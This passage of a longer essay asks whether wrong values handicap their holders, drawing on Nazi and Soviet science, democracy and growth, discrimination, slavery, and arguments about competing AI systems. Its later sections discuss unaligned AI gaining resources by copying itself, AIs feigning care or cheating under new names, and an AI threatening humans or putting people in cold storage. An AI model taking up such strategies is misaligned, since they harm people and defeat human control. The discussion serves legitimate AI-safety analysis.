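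So far, this argument gives everyone a reason to protect criticism of means. Chemists who want a better nerve gas need honest colleagues as much as chemists who want a malaria drug. To extend the argument to people's ends, Deutsch needs the further premise that bad values go with false beliefs.

*How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?* (Deutsch, 2002) defends that premise. Deutsch accepts that nobody can deduce a moral claim from a factual one, but thinks that moral and factual explanations depend on each other. One of his examples is that a guest at a dinner with Osama bin Laden believed Americans had feared a coup during the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another is that creationists have difficulty understanding what the theory of evolution claims. He thinks that, as a general principle, right values go with true theories and wrong values with false ones.

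He chose examples that fit, but they don't show much of a handicap. A false belief handicaps people only when they have to act on it, and al-Qaeda's members could be deluded about American politics and still learn to fly planes.

Deutsch's account of how bad ideas spread also suggests that the penalty could be small. He calls an idea anti-rational if it survives by disabling its holder's ability to criticise it. Such an idea lasts longer if it doesn't impair the rest of the holder's thinking, since the holder has to stay alive to pass it on. Deutsch argues that long-lived religions therefore make people fear particular supernatural beings without making them fearful in general. By the same reasoning, selection among ideas would favour dogmas that create only small blind spots. For example, a paperclip maximiser might never question whether to make paperclips while still questioning everything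 about its factories.

### Expelled scientists and banned genetics

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many of their staff with departments that lost nobody. He also examined what happened to departments whose buildings Allied bombers later damaged. He measured changes in output in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output varied.

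| Loss | Short-run fall in output | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of scientific staff | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing the most eminent scientists was especially damaging. Research in some fields now needs far more expensive equipment than it did in the 1930s, so buildings might matter more if the comparison were repeated today.

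In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that the same dismissals also harmed doctoral students in mathematics. When the quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal.

These comparisons are between German universities, so they don't measure how far Germany fell behind its rivals. But some of the scientists went to work for those rivals. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that American patents rose by about 31% in the fields of chemistry where émigrés from Germany worked.

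This is good evidence that a value that is wrong by nearly any moral standard can damage its holder's ability to solve problems. But the damage depended on who the victims were. If the Nazis had persecuted only groups with no scientists among them, the persecution would have been just as wrong, but the departments would have lost nobody.

The Soviet government damaged the country's biology by suppressing genetics and persecuting biologists. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that plants could inherit changes their parents had acquired, such as those caused by chilling the seed. Stalin supported him. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities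 stopped teaching genetics, and by a common estimate about 3,000 biologists were fired or imprisoned.

Lysenko kept much of his power until 1965. By then, biologists elsewhere had discovered the structure of DNA and worked out most of the genetic code. Soviet farms were also late to adopt the hybrid maize that American farmers had been planting since the 1930s.

Nobody can say reliably how much food the Soviet Union lost because of Lysenko, since war, bad weather and forced collectivisation also reduced harvests. But the case fits Popper's fourth step closely. Lysenko's theory about plants was false, and it lasted because the government valued loyalty more than evidence and had silenced the people who could have corrected it.

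### Do open societies grow faster?

If open societies correct their mistakes sooner, they might also grow richer. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tested this on 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, when there were 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because countries tend to become democratic just after a temporary fall in income, and incomes would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

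They dealt with this problem in three ways. They modelled each country's past income directly, and they compared countries that became democratic with others whose incomes had followed a similar path. They also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so a country may change partly because its neighbours have. All three methods produced similar results. After 25 years, income per person in a country that had become democratic was roughly 20% higher than it would otherwise have been.

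This works out to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Compounding that over centuries would be a mistake, because the estimate describes a gradual rise to a higher level of income rather than permanently faster growth.

China, which grew very fast under one-party rule, is the obvious counter-example. China is only one country, but Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds that the average relationship has also reversed. In his main estimate for 2001–2019, a country one standard deviation more democratic, about the gap between Denmark and Mexico, grew 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly. Because authoritarian governments may exaggerate their growth, Narita also used satellite data to measure how fast countries' lights brightened at night, and found a similar result.

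To separate cause from coincidence, Narita used old conditions that help predict how democratic a country is now, such as death rates among European colonists. This works only if those conditions don't affect recent growth in some other way. They might, although his results changed little when he allowed for this and for differences in initial income. He compared more democratic countries with less democratic ones, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues followed countries as they changed. Narita found that countries that became more democratic also grew more slowly, but he could not establish that democracy was the cause.

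Narita thinks populism and protectionism reduced trade and investment in many democracies. Voters who were free to criticise these policies chose them anyway. Popper could reply that voters may yet change their minds, and that two decades is a short time. Narita also finds that democracy reduced inequality and slowed the growth of carbon emissions. If voters wanted those things enough to accept less growth, their values would be a competitive handicap even though they had made no mistake.

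Neither study isolates free criticism from other features of democracy, such as elections and limits on the executive. Together they make it hard to believe that openness brings a large, dependable economic advantage in every period.

### How competition could produce kindness

People also care about values other than openness to criticism. Beren Millidge's December 2025 talk also covers affection, fairness and anger at cheats. It responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes a world where competition eliminates everything that doesn't help its holder compete. The worry is that AI systems will all end up wanting only growth if they can copy themselves quickly.

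Millidge answers that human values came from intense competition, since groups that cooperate and punish cheats tend to win. Evolution therefore favoured people who liked their companions and got angry with cheats. Even envy helps, on this view, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideas that parents can teach, such as justice and duty. Since nothing in this process is unique to humans, Millidge thinks a society of competing AI systems might develop something similar.

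Millidge also doubts that competition makes everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they have evolved into many species. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. He compares this to weaker parties uniting against whoever is winning.

The argument depends on several conditions, and AI agents may fail some of them.

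Agents can restrain one another only if their power is roughly equal. Suppose one agent has 30% of all resources and seven others have 10% each. It can defeat any one of them, but any four can defeat it if they stay together. If it had 60%, it could defeat all the others combined. AI systems might reach that point more easily than humans, because a system that acquires more computers can run more copies of itself and doesn't have to persuade them to join.

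Agents also need something to gain from trade. People want many different things at different times, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples have less to offer each other, and may fight over steel. A commenter on the talk suggests that they could merge into a single agent that weights each goal by the bargaining power of the AI that held it, say 99% for paperclips and 1% for staples. The merger would avoid a war without making either AI kinder.

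Memory and reputation reduce the gains from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, someone who cheats a cooperator gains 2 units in that round. If the victim never cooperates with him again, he loses 2 units in every later round. Cheating therefore leaves him worse off on average if every round has more than an even chance of being followed by another.

AI systems could do better than humans here, since they might remember every deal and might not grow old and stop caring about their reputations. They might also be able to read each other's internal states, which would make lying very difficult. But software can change its name. An agent that cheated under a new name in every deal would earn 7 units each time somebody trusted it, and its victims could never retaliate.

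The last condition is less intuitive. Millidge thinks a rule such as "do not steal" is an easy-to-use summary of a complicated calculation about when stealing would backfire. People follow the rule because they can't do the calculation every time. Suppose an agent could get away with cheating in 2% of its deals, and would gain 10 units each time. Identifying those deals would gain it an average of 0.2 units per deal. If the calculation uses up 1 unit per deal, the agent does better by always being honest. If it uses up 0.1 units, the agent does better by calculating each time and cheating when it would gain.

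Faster computers could therefore remove the advantage of simple moral rules. Millidge accepts that very capable AI systems might keep cooperating, perhaps forever, without having values in the moral philosopher's sense.

### Who benefits from the kindness

In the discussion of Millidge's talk, one commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for her own sake from finding the friendship useful. Someone who only finds it useful will betray her as soon as circumstances change. Shared evolutionary history gave humans some real affection for each other, but an AI that understood strategy well enough could get the same benefits by pretending to care.

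Even real affection might not extend to humans. Another commenter points out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third brings up what humans have done to other species. Humans are unusually good at cooperating with each other, yet they raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food. The animals can't join a coalition, offer a trade or punish cheating. If Millidge's conditions explain why people treat each other well, they also help explain why people treat animals badly. Humans could end up in the animals' position among much more capable machines.

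Free criticism does not reliably prevent cruelty either. Thucydides describes how the Athenian assembly voted in 427 BC to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. When the assembly debated the matter again the next day, Diodotus told the citizens to consider their own interests instead of justice, and argued that future rebels would never surrender if they expected to die anyway. The assembly narrowly changed its mind, and a ship carrying the new decision reached Mytilene just in time to prevent the massacre. Eleven years later the Athenians captured Melos, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Open debate had corrected a mistake about what would benefit Athens, but it did not protect people whose deaths seemed to do Athens no harm.

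A dictatorship may also be able to allow criticism only where it needs it. In 1949 Soviet officials planned a conference that threatened to do to physics what Lysenko had done to genetics. The historian David Holloway recounts a story in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, warned that without relativity and quantum mechanics there would be no bomb. Stalin cancelled the conference, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. The nuclear programme also had an imprisoned geneticist, Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, studying radiation in a secret laboratory while universities could not teach genetics.

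A government that protects independent thinkers because it needs them to build weapons can't be sure they will confine themselves to that subject. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which gave him unusual freedom to speak. In 1964 he publicly opposed the election of one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences, and the members rejected the candidate. Sakharov later became the country's best-known dissident. But it took more than fifteen years for such protection to help geneticists much.

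There have been too few contests between open and closed societies to show how much suppressing criticism handicaps a society. Deutsch himself believes that every society before the modern West either suppressed change or collapsed within a few generations. He counts Athens and Florence among those that collapsed, so if openness was an advantage, it was not enough to save them. The modern record is short and mixed. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists and lost the Second World War, but the Soviet Union, where Vavilov died in prison during the war, was on the winning side.

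## Discrimination and slavery as historical tests

Contests between whole societies are rare, but thousands of firms open and close every year, so economists have much more evidence from firms about how much a value handicaps the people who hold it. Prejudice against groups of workers or customers and the belief that one may own other people both have long records in markets. Both are wrong by any moral standard that counts everyone's interests, although many of the people who held them would have defended them on reflection.

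### The price of prejudice

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated prejudice as something employers pay for. An employer with what he called a taste for discrimination behaves as if workers from the disliked group cost more than their wages.

Suppose black and white workers are equally productive, but black workers earn $36,000 a year and white workers earn $40,000. Each firm employs ten people and has $450,000 a year left for wages and profit after its other costs. An owner whose prejudice is equivalent to an extra cost of *d* a year per black worker will hire black workers if *d* is less than $4,000.

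| Owner's prejudice (*d*) | Whom the owner hires | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Black workers | $360,000 | $90,000 |
| $3,000 | Black workers | $360,000 | $90,000 |
| $6,000 | White workers | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | White workers | $400,000 | $50,000 |

The owners who hire only white workers each give up $40,000 a year, so the fanatic in the last row loses no more than the owner above him. The mildly prejudiced owner loses nothing, because his prejudice is too weak to change whom he hires. An owner's losses under competition therefore depend on whom he hires, whatever his attitude.

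The economist Kenneth Arrow reasoned that in a perfectly competitive market only the least discriminatory firms should survive in the long run, because they are more profitable and can expand at the expense of the others. Charles and Guryan (2007) recall in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination* that Arrow complained that the model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

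Even so, prejudiced owners can survive in this model. As unprejudiced firms expand, they bid up black workers' wages. Once those wages reach $40,000, an owner who hires only white workers pays no more than anyone else and is no longer at a disadvantage. Competition could therefore close the wage gap while some owners remain prejudiced and keep all-white workforces.

### When prejudice costs the owner little or nothing

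Becker's argument works differently if it is the customers who are prejudiced. Imagine a restaurant in 1950 that has 100 white customers a day, could attract 20 black travellers, and makes $1 from each meal. If serving everyone would drive 30 white customers to the segregated restaurant across the street, the owner would lose $10 a day by doing it. If there were no other restaurant nearby and only five white customers would stay at home, he would gain $15 a day.

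Lisa Cook, Maggie Jones, Trevon Logan and David Rosé tested this idea with the Green Books, guides that listed businesses friendly to black motorists from 1936 to 1966 (Grabmeier 2022, *How white consumers helped drive discrimination by businesses*). Deaths in the Second World War reduced the number of white customers in some counties more than in others, and a 10% increase in white war deaths led to a 0.65% increase in the number of listed businesses. When black migration raised a county's black population by 10%, the share of hotels that did not discriminate rose by 2.2% on average, and the share of restaurants by 0.6%. Businesses responded to the change in customers, but so weakly that Logan thinks black Americans would never have gained equal access without the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

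In *Competition and Consumer Discrimination*, Jones, Logan and colleagues (2025) later found that the increases were concentrated in the least competitive markets, where white customers had the fewest alternatives. An owner who wanted to treat customers equally could best afford to do so when he had little competition, which is the opposite of what Becker's model of employers predicts.

Prejudiced co-workers can also make discrimination profitable. If white workers demand extra pay to work beside black colleagues, an unprejudiced owner can save money by hiring only one group. Charles and Guryan add that prejudiced owners may stay in business because closing would mean finding a job, perhaps alongside the people they wanted to avoid. The usual argument that they would close assumes that they would stop being prejudiced as soon as they became employees.

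A lower profit also does not force an owner to close. The owner who makes $50,000 instead of $90,000 will carry on if he could earn only $45,000 elsewhere. An unprejudiced buyer could offer him a good price for the firm, since it would be worth more in her hands. But in a model that Matthew Goldberg published in 1982, some owners enjoy employing white people, and they have to own a firm to do so. Such an owner may refuse to sell, much as someone might keep an unprofitable vineyard because he likes making wine. He still has less money to invest than his rivals, but this competitive handicap need not ruin him.

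Becker expected discrimination to last where competition was weak. In a more recent theoretical paper, Carniglia and Ribeiro (2025) suggest that competition can sometimes make discrimination worse. They consider employers who don't know how productive a worker is and could find out by hiring her. If she proves productive, rival firms can bid for her, so the firm that took the risk keeps less of the benefit. The more competition there is, the less reason a firm has to risk hiring people from groups that employers know little about.

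### Does competition reduce discrimination?

American banking provides one of the better tests. Until the 1970s, most states restricted where banks could open branches, which protected existing banks from competition. States then lifted these restrictions at different times over about 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) compared the wages of bank employees with those of other workers, in states that had deregulated and in states that had not. After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by 3%. A woman who had earned 70% as much as a man would then have earned about 77% as much, although her own pay had fallen slightly. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) found that women's share of managerial jobs also rose by about 4 percentage points.

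States deregulated at different times, so national trends cannot easily explain the result. It is therefore fairly good evidence that competition narrowed the pay gap between men and women. It is weaker evidence that prejudice caused the gap. Banks might have shared their profits mainly with men because men bargained harder or had more senior jobs.

*Market competition and discrimination* reports a field experiment comparing local rice buyers, who have little competition, with wholesale buyers, who have a lot. Local buyers offered farmers from an ethnic minority less than other farmers, even though buyers judged the two groups' rice to be of equal quality. Wholesale buyers offered both groups the same price. Yet a second experiment and survey answers indicated that both kinds of buyer were prejudiced against the minority. The two kinds of buyer may differ in other ways, but the result fits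 the second row of the table above, in which a prejudiced owner hires as an unprejudiced one would.

Competition can also correct false beliefs about a group. In *The Power to Discriminate*, Dodini and Willén (2026) studied workers in Norway who lost their jobs when firms closed or laid off many people at once. They matched immigrants from non-Western countries with native workers who had held the same job at the same firm for the same wage. Where a few employers dominated the local labour market, the immigrants were less likely than the natives to find work and earned less when they did. In highly competitive labour markets, these gaps were minimal.

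Even in the concentrated markets, the gaps disappeared within five years, mainly because immigrants' pay caught up inside the firms that had hired them. Managers who had recently worked with non-Western immigrants also discriminated less. Dodini and Willén conclude that most of the discrimination came from mistaken beliefs about how productive immigrants were. If so, the employers made an error of efficacy, and the case is little evidence of whether competition removes dislike.

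They also find that a firm's power over its customers made no separate difference once they accounted for its power over workers. They suggest that earlier studies of competition between sellers, such as the banking study, may have detected employers' power over workers instead.

Discrimination can persist even in a very competitive market. In *Does Competition Eliminate Discrimination?*, Li, Lang and Leong studied street sex workers in Singapore, where clients could easily compare prices and there were more workers than clients wanted. Some of the discrimination seemed aimed at making money, such as asking white clients for higher prices because they seemed willing to pay more. But workers also avoided Indian clients, asked them for much more, and made fewer deals with them, which looks more like dislike. People who work for themselves can act on a prejudice if they are willing to earn less.

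### Do discriminating firms fail?

Weber and Zulehner (2010), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 Austrian firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. They treated a low share of women relative to other firms in the same industry as a sign of prejudice. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, a large difference given that half of the new firms closed within about six years. Firms with an unusually high share of women lasted about as long as typical firms.

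A bad manager might both overlook good female candidates and make other costly mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. Weber and Zulehner therefore looked at firms that hired more men because more men were looking for work in that industry and region. These firms also seemed to close sooner, though the estimates were less precise. If so, this supports the idea that the workforce itself was the problem, but it also means that an owner with no prejudice could have the same handicap.

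Some firms avoided closure by changing. Among firms that survived at least five years, those that began with the fewest women increased their share of women the most. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) reports something similar among American car dealers, where competition worked through better decisions by surviving firms rather than through closures.

In 2004, Devah Pager and her colleagues measured discrimination more directly by sending teams of three young men, one white, one black and one Latino, to apply for jobs at New York businesses with equivalent résumés. Black applicants received a callback or an offer 15% of the time, compared with 31% for white applicants. *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) reports on whether 139 employers still existed in 2010, after the financial crisis. Of those that had discriminated, 36% had closed, compared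 with 17% of the others.

The difference in closure rates remained when Pager controlled for size, sales and industry. But only 33 employers had discriminated, so their 36% closure rate represents about 12 closures. Four fewer would have lowered the rate to 24%. Pager also warns that discrimination may not have caused the closures. Employers who hire on gut feeling may also invest that way, in which case their bad judgement would be the handicap.

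Charles and Guryan tested Becker's prediction about wages using surveys of racial attitudes from 1972 to 2004. In Becker's model, black workers find jobs with the least prejudiced employers first, so the most prejudiced people in a state should not affect black wages. Consistent with this, black men earned less, relative to white men, in states where the least prejudiced tenth of white people were more prejudiced than in other states, and the attitudes of the most prejudiced tenth made no difference. The published version, *Prejudice and Wages* (2008), attributes a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

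These are correlations across about 45 states, which differ in many other ways. The pattern did hold after controlling for test scores and schooling. If the causal interpretation is right, the market was moving black workers away from the worst employers, as Becker said it would, but it had not closed the gap, as Arrow expected it would.

Large, successful companies discriminate too. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted about 24% of applicants, but were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact those with distinctively black names. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost to discrimination.

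More profitable companies discriminated less, as Becker would predict. But this may be because profitable companies have better personnel departments, and companies that centralised their hiring also discriminated much less. Discrimination was greater in industries where employees deal with customers, which fits the idea that some employers were catering to their customers' prejudice. All these companies had already competed very successfully, so any disadvantage from discriminating had not prevented their success.

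### Did slavery pay?

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that slave labour was the most expensive in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no reason to work hard. He thought people kept slaves partly because they loved to dominate others. On this account, slave owners gave up profit to satisfy a preference, much like employers with Becker's taste for discrimination. In the early twentieth century, the historian Ulrich Phillips similarly argued that many planters in the slaveholding American South had been losing money because the price of slaves had risen so far above what cotton could justify.

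Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested whether slavery was profitable in 1958 by calculating the return on buying a slave as an investment. They compared the cost of the person, the land and the upkeep with the value of the cotton and, for women, of the children the owner could sell or put to work. The return was roughly 4.5% to 8% a year on most plantations and 10% or more on the best land, so planters earned about as much as they could have from other investments.

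Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went much further in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They put the average return at about 10%, and calculated that slave farms in the South produced 35% more than family farms in the North from the same land, labour and equipment. They attributed much of this difference to the gang system, in which large groups worked at a pace set by an overseer.

Fogel and Engerman's critics, including Paul David, Peter Temin, Richard Sutch and Gavin Wright, disputed the 35% figure. Wright pointed out that it came from a year with an exceptional cotton harvest and very strong world demand, when any farm that could grow cotton would have looked efficient, whoever worked on it. David and Temin objected to calling a system efficient because it forced people to work harder than they would have chosen to. Herbert Gutman attacked the book's account of how owners treated slaves. Fogel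 and Engerman had calculated that one Louisiana planter whipped each worker 0.7 times a year on average, and Gutman showed that this meant someone was whipped every four or five days. But few of the critics returned to the view that slavery lost its owners money.

Slavery could be both profitable and enormously wasteful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a free farm worker produces crops worth $100 a year and is willing to work for $80, which leaves the landowner $20. Enslaved and forced to work longer, he produces crops worth $120. His food and clothing cost the owner $30 and an overseer costs $20, so the owner keeps $70. If the worker would have freely accepted these conditions only for at least $200, he is $170 worse off, while the owner is only $50 better off.

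The example also shows why a return of 10% understates what slavery was worth to owners. If the owner sells the worker for $700, the buyer makes 10% a year, perhaps no more than he could have made from railway shares, because the seller has already collected the expected profits in the price. An investor who thought slavery wrong could therefore buy the shares instead and lose very little. But a planter who changed his mind and freed ten people gave up $7,000, and his neighbours could go on using their slaves to grow more cotton.

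Slaveholders also corrected their mistakes about what worked. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found in 2008 that the amount of cotton an enslaved worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, and credited much of the increase to better varieties of cotton. Other historians put more weight on violence. On either explanation, planters became better at growing cotton and remained just as willing to own people.

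### What ended slavery

If slavery was already declining before it was abolished, competition might still explain why it ended. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known case for this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution, and that industrialists who no longer needed them turned against the slave trade and then slavery.

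Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and their trade was growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it promised slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave the enslaved nothing. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. Giving up slavery was a handicap at least in the sugar market, where Jamaica's output fell sharply after emancipation while Cuba's slave plantations expanded.

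Enslaved people ended slavery in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, through a revolt that began in 1791 and led to Haiti's independence. In the United States, slavery ended because the South lost the Civil War. Slave prices were near their peak in 1860, which suggests that buyers expected slavery to last for decades.

Williams's argument holds up better as a claim about politics. Abolition was easier for Britain because its economy no longer depended mainly on slaves and its industrial wealth helped it afford the cost. In the American Civil War, the Union had more than twice as many people as the Confederacy and most of the country's factories. Perhaps slavery had weakened the South by drawing money into land and slaves instead of industry. It also gave the enslaved a reason to help the Union, and about 180,000 black soldiers served in its army. Slavery may have enriched individual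 slaveholders while handicapping them as a group. But it took a war for that handicap to matter, and a different outcome might have preserved slavery for much longer.

### Who bears the cost

An employer's prejudice is a handicap because the employer bears part of the loss it causes. In the example at the start of this section, the owner with the $6,000 prejudice loses $40,000 a year by refusing to hire people who would work for less. Enslaved people bore most of the harm of slavery and had no way to make the owner compensate them. Competition responds to the losses a value causes its holder, so it put some pressure on the prejudiced employer and very little on the slaveholder.

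Richard Hornbeck and Trevon Logan count the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people, which the usual accounts leave out, and estimate that emancipation brought gains equivalent to raising American productivity by between 4% and 35%. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how to value what enslaved people lost. Another indication of these costs is Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch's 1977 estimate that the rural black population worked between 28% and 37% fewer hours per person after emancipation. Planters recorded this as a shortage of labour, though the freed people had regained the time for themselves.

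The contrast between prejudice and slavery is not a sharp one. Prejudice also harms its victims, since each black worker in the example earns $4,000 less than an equally productive white worker. Slavery also burdened slaveholders, who had to pay overseers and faced escapes and the danger of revolt. The law shifted some of these burdens to other people. Southern states made white men serve on slave patrols whether or not they owned slaves, and from 1850 a federal law required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped.

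Prejudice can also be profitable for a group that uses the law to enforce it. In 1922, white miners in South Africa went on strike because mine owners planned to replace some of them with black workers on lower wages. The owners wanted to cut costs, much as employers do in Becker's model. The government crushed the strike, but its successor passed a law in 1926 that reserved many skilled jobs for whites. The white miners' prejudice then raised their wages at the expense of black workers and the mine owners.

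Becker's penalty depends on whether the victims can work for someone else. A prejudiced owner loses money because a rival can hire the people he rejects. Slaveholders avoided this loss because their workers could not leave. After emancipation, southern states passed laws that punished workers for leaving before their contracts ended and fined employers who hired them away. Jennifer Roback argued in 1984 that planters needed these laws because each of them could profit by offering a neighbour's workers better pay.

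## Copying the strategies of rivals with worse values

Perhaps people with good values can usually keep up with their rivals by finding an acceptable version of what those rivals do, like the investor who bought railway shares instead of slaves. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examines how far this holds when humans compete with AI systems that do not share their goals.

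### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose such AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If the AI systems' best plan is to build factories and trade, each group can do the same. The world then contains 100 equal parties following the same plan, so each should expect 1% of the influence over the long-run future, and humans together should expect 99%.

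This reasoning relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Humans need flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later, because they do not yet know what they will want in the long run. Someone who later decides to cure diseases can use a factory that can switch products, but not a warehouse full of paperclips. So the humans can copy how the AI acquires factories without copying what it eventually makes in them.

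The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where one player can sometimes adopt any winning plan the other might have had. Humans wouldn't need to spy on a rival to do this. Christiano imagines that they have their own AI systems, which search for good plans as effectively as the rival does.

Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1. Taylor's result covers symmetric games, in which two players who swapped actions would also swap shares, so a player's share depends on what everyone does but not on who the player is.

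By Taylor's theorem, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, can guarantee itself an average of at least that fraction of the shares if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. It does this by forming *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side. Each group picks its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the opponents. By symmetry, every group expects the same share as the opponents, so the opponents can expect at most 1/*k*. Christiano's example is the case where *k* is 100.

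The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 65% of the players can form only one full-sized copy of an opponent with 35%, so the theorem guarantees it half the shares. A commenter on Taylor's post found that no better general guarantee is possible, because in some games a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

Taylor also warns that a strategy that works in one place may not work elsewhere. If a rival grows rich by drilling for oil on its own land, someone who drills to the same depth on other land may find nothing. The copier needs the rival's general method, such as how it decides where to drill, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the rival's behaviour.

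### What would follow if the assumption held

The third premise of the argument about competition was that having the wrong values does not reduce an agent's control of resources. Christiano assumes that humans could match an unaligned AI, so good values would be no handicap. If the AI could also match the humans, bad values would be no handicap either. The premise would then hold, and competition would reward whoever pursued their goals most skilfully, whatever those goals were.

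Christiano does not think copying always works in both directions, though. Many people prefer to deal with others who share their values, and someone with rare values who copies this strategy will find fewer partners than someone with common values. An honest trader in a city of thieves would have this disadvantage, and so would a thief in a city of honest traders, because it depends on how common a value is, not on whether the value is wrong.

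### Unable to copy, or unwilling

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates some of the difficulties of copying a rival with the example of a hedge fund that accidentally gives a tenth of its money to a competitor. The fund could divide the rest into nine equal parts and invest each as the competitor does. This fails if the competitor hides its methods, or if the fund lacks engineers who can carry them out. Both problems limit the fund's ability to copy. Its values hold it back if it understands a strategy and could carry it out, but refuses because it finds the strategy wrong.

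Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Ten of them fall into six groups according to what causes the disadvantage.

| Cause of the disadvantage | Failures on Christiano's list | How serious he thinks they are |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty in building agents with the chosen values | Unaligned AI; institutions with their own aims; values that drift between generations | AI alignment is the most important of the eleven; the other two worry him less |
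| Dependence on humans | Humans are easy to harm; humans may be easy to manipulate | Manipulation could be a huge liability; people can defend themselves, at a cost |
| Scruples about means | Part of "other preferences" | Probably small, though he is not confident |
| Threats and recklessness | Bargaining that favours some values; indifference to disaster | Threats could be a big deal; recklessness probably is not |
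| Spending on the present | The rest of "other preferences" | A one-time loss |
| Ease of coordination or persuasion | Goals that are easy to combine; values that are easy to spread | Coordination is probably manageable; persuasion matters more than human fragility |

The eleventh is that civilisations like ours may exist inside computer simulations, and part of our influence may come from affecting how those simulations turn out. Christiano sees no obvious way this would break the assumption.

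### Building agents with the chosen values

If every very intelligent AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else. Humans' handicap would be a lack of know-how, since they would want the right thing but not know how to build a machine that wanted it too. Their values would also matter if some values were harder to build into a machine than others.

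Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) proposes a way to measure how well a training method serves different goals. The measure ranks all the ways a system could act by how well they serve a given goal. If the trained system does as well as a random pick from the top fraction *q*, its optimisation power for that goal is −log<sub>2</sub> *q*. A system that matches a random pick from the top thousandth has a power of about 10, and one that matches a random pick from the top millionth has a power of about 20. Hubinger calls a training method compatible with strategy-stealing if these scores differ little across the goals people might want to give the system.

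Suppose a system scores 20 for making money and 10 for improving the world. Hubinger imagines such a system in the hands of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who presumably wants profits for the company but also wants other people to be happy. The system tries to do whatever Pichai asks. He might give it a great deal of power because it makes money so well, or because Google's competitors use similar systems. His other values could then lose out in the long run, because profit is easier to measure than happiness and so gets the resources.

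Large organisations raise a similar problem. If groups of people work much better when they pursue a number, such as sales, society might end up pursuing such numbers. Christiano thinks this is a real but smaller danger because companies are still quite weak compared with the people they depend on. Most of a company's influence goes into paying its workers and shareholders.

People have also had trouble passing their values to their descendants. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make later generations carry them out, while one who wanted later generations to decide for themselves only had to avoid doing anything rash. The first nobleman's handicap came partly from what he wanted, since values that tolerate change are easier to pass on. Christiano considers this difficulty in passing on values the most important way strategy-stealing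 has failed historically. It troubles him less than other kinds of value drift because he thinks later generations may be wiser, and because machines may soon make most decisions, so each generation would not need to hand over control to the next.

### Fragile and persuadable humans

A paperclip maximiser can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need, and humans cannot threaten it in the same way. It may have its own weaknesses, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure. But an AI that serves humans has an extra burden if it needs living people to tell it what they want. In an extreme case, the AI could put some people in cold storage and revive them after the danger passed. Christiano thinks this would work, that most people would hate it, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

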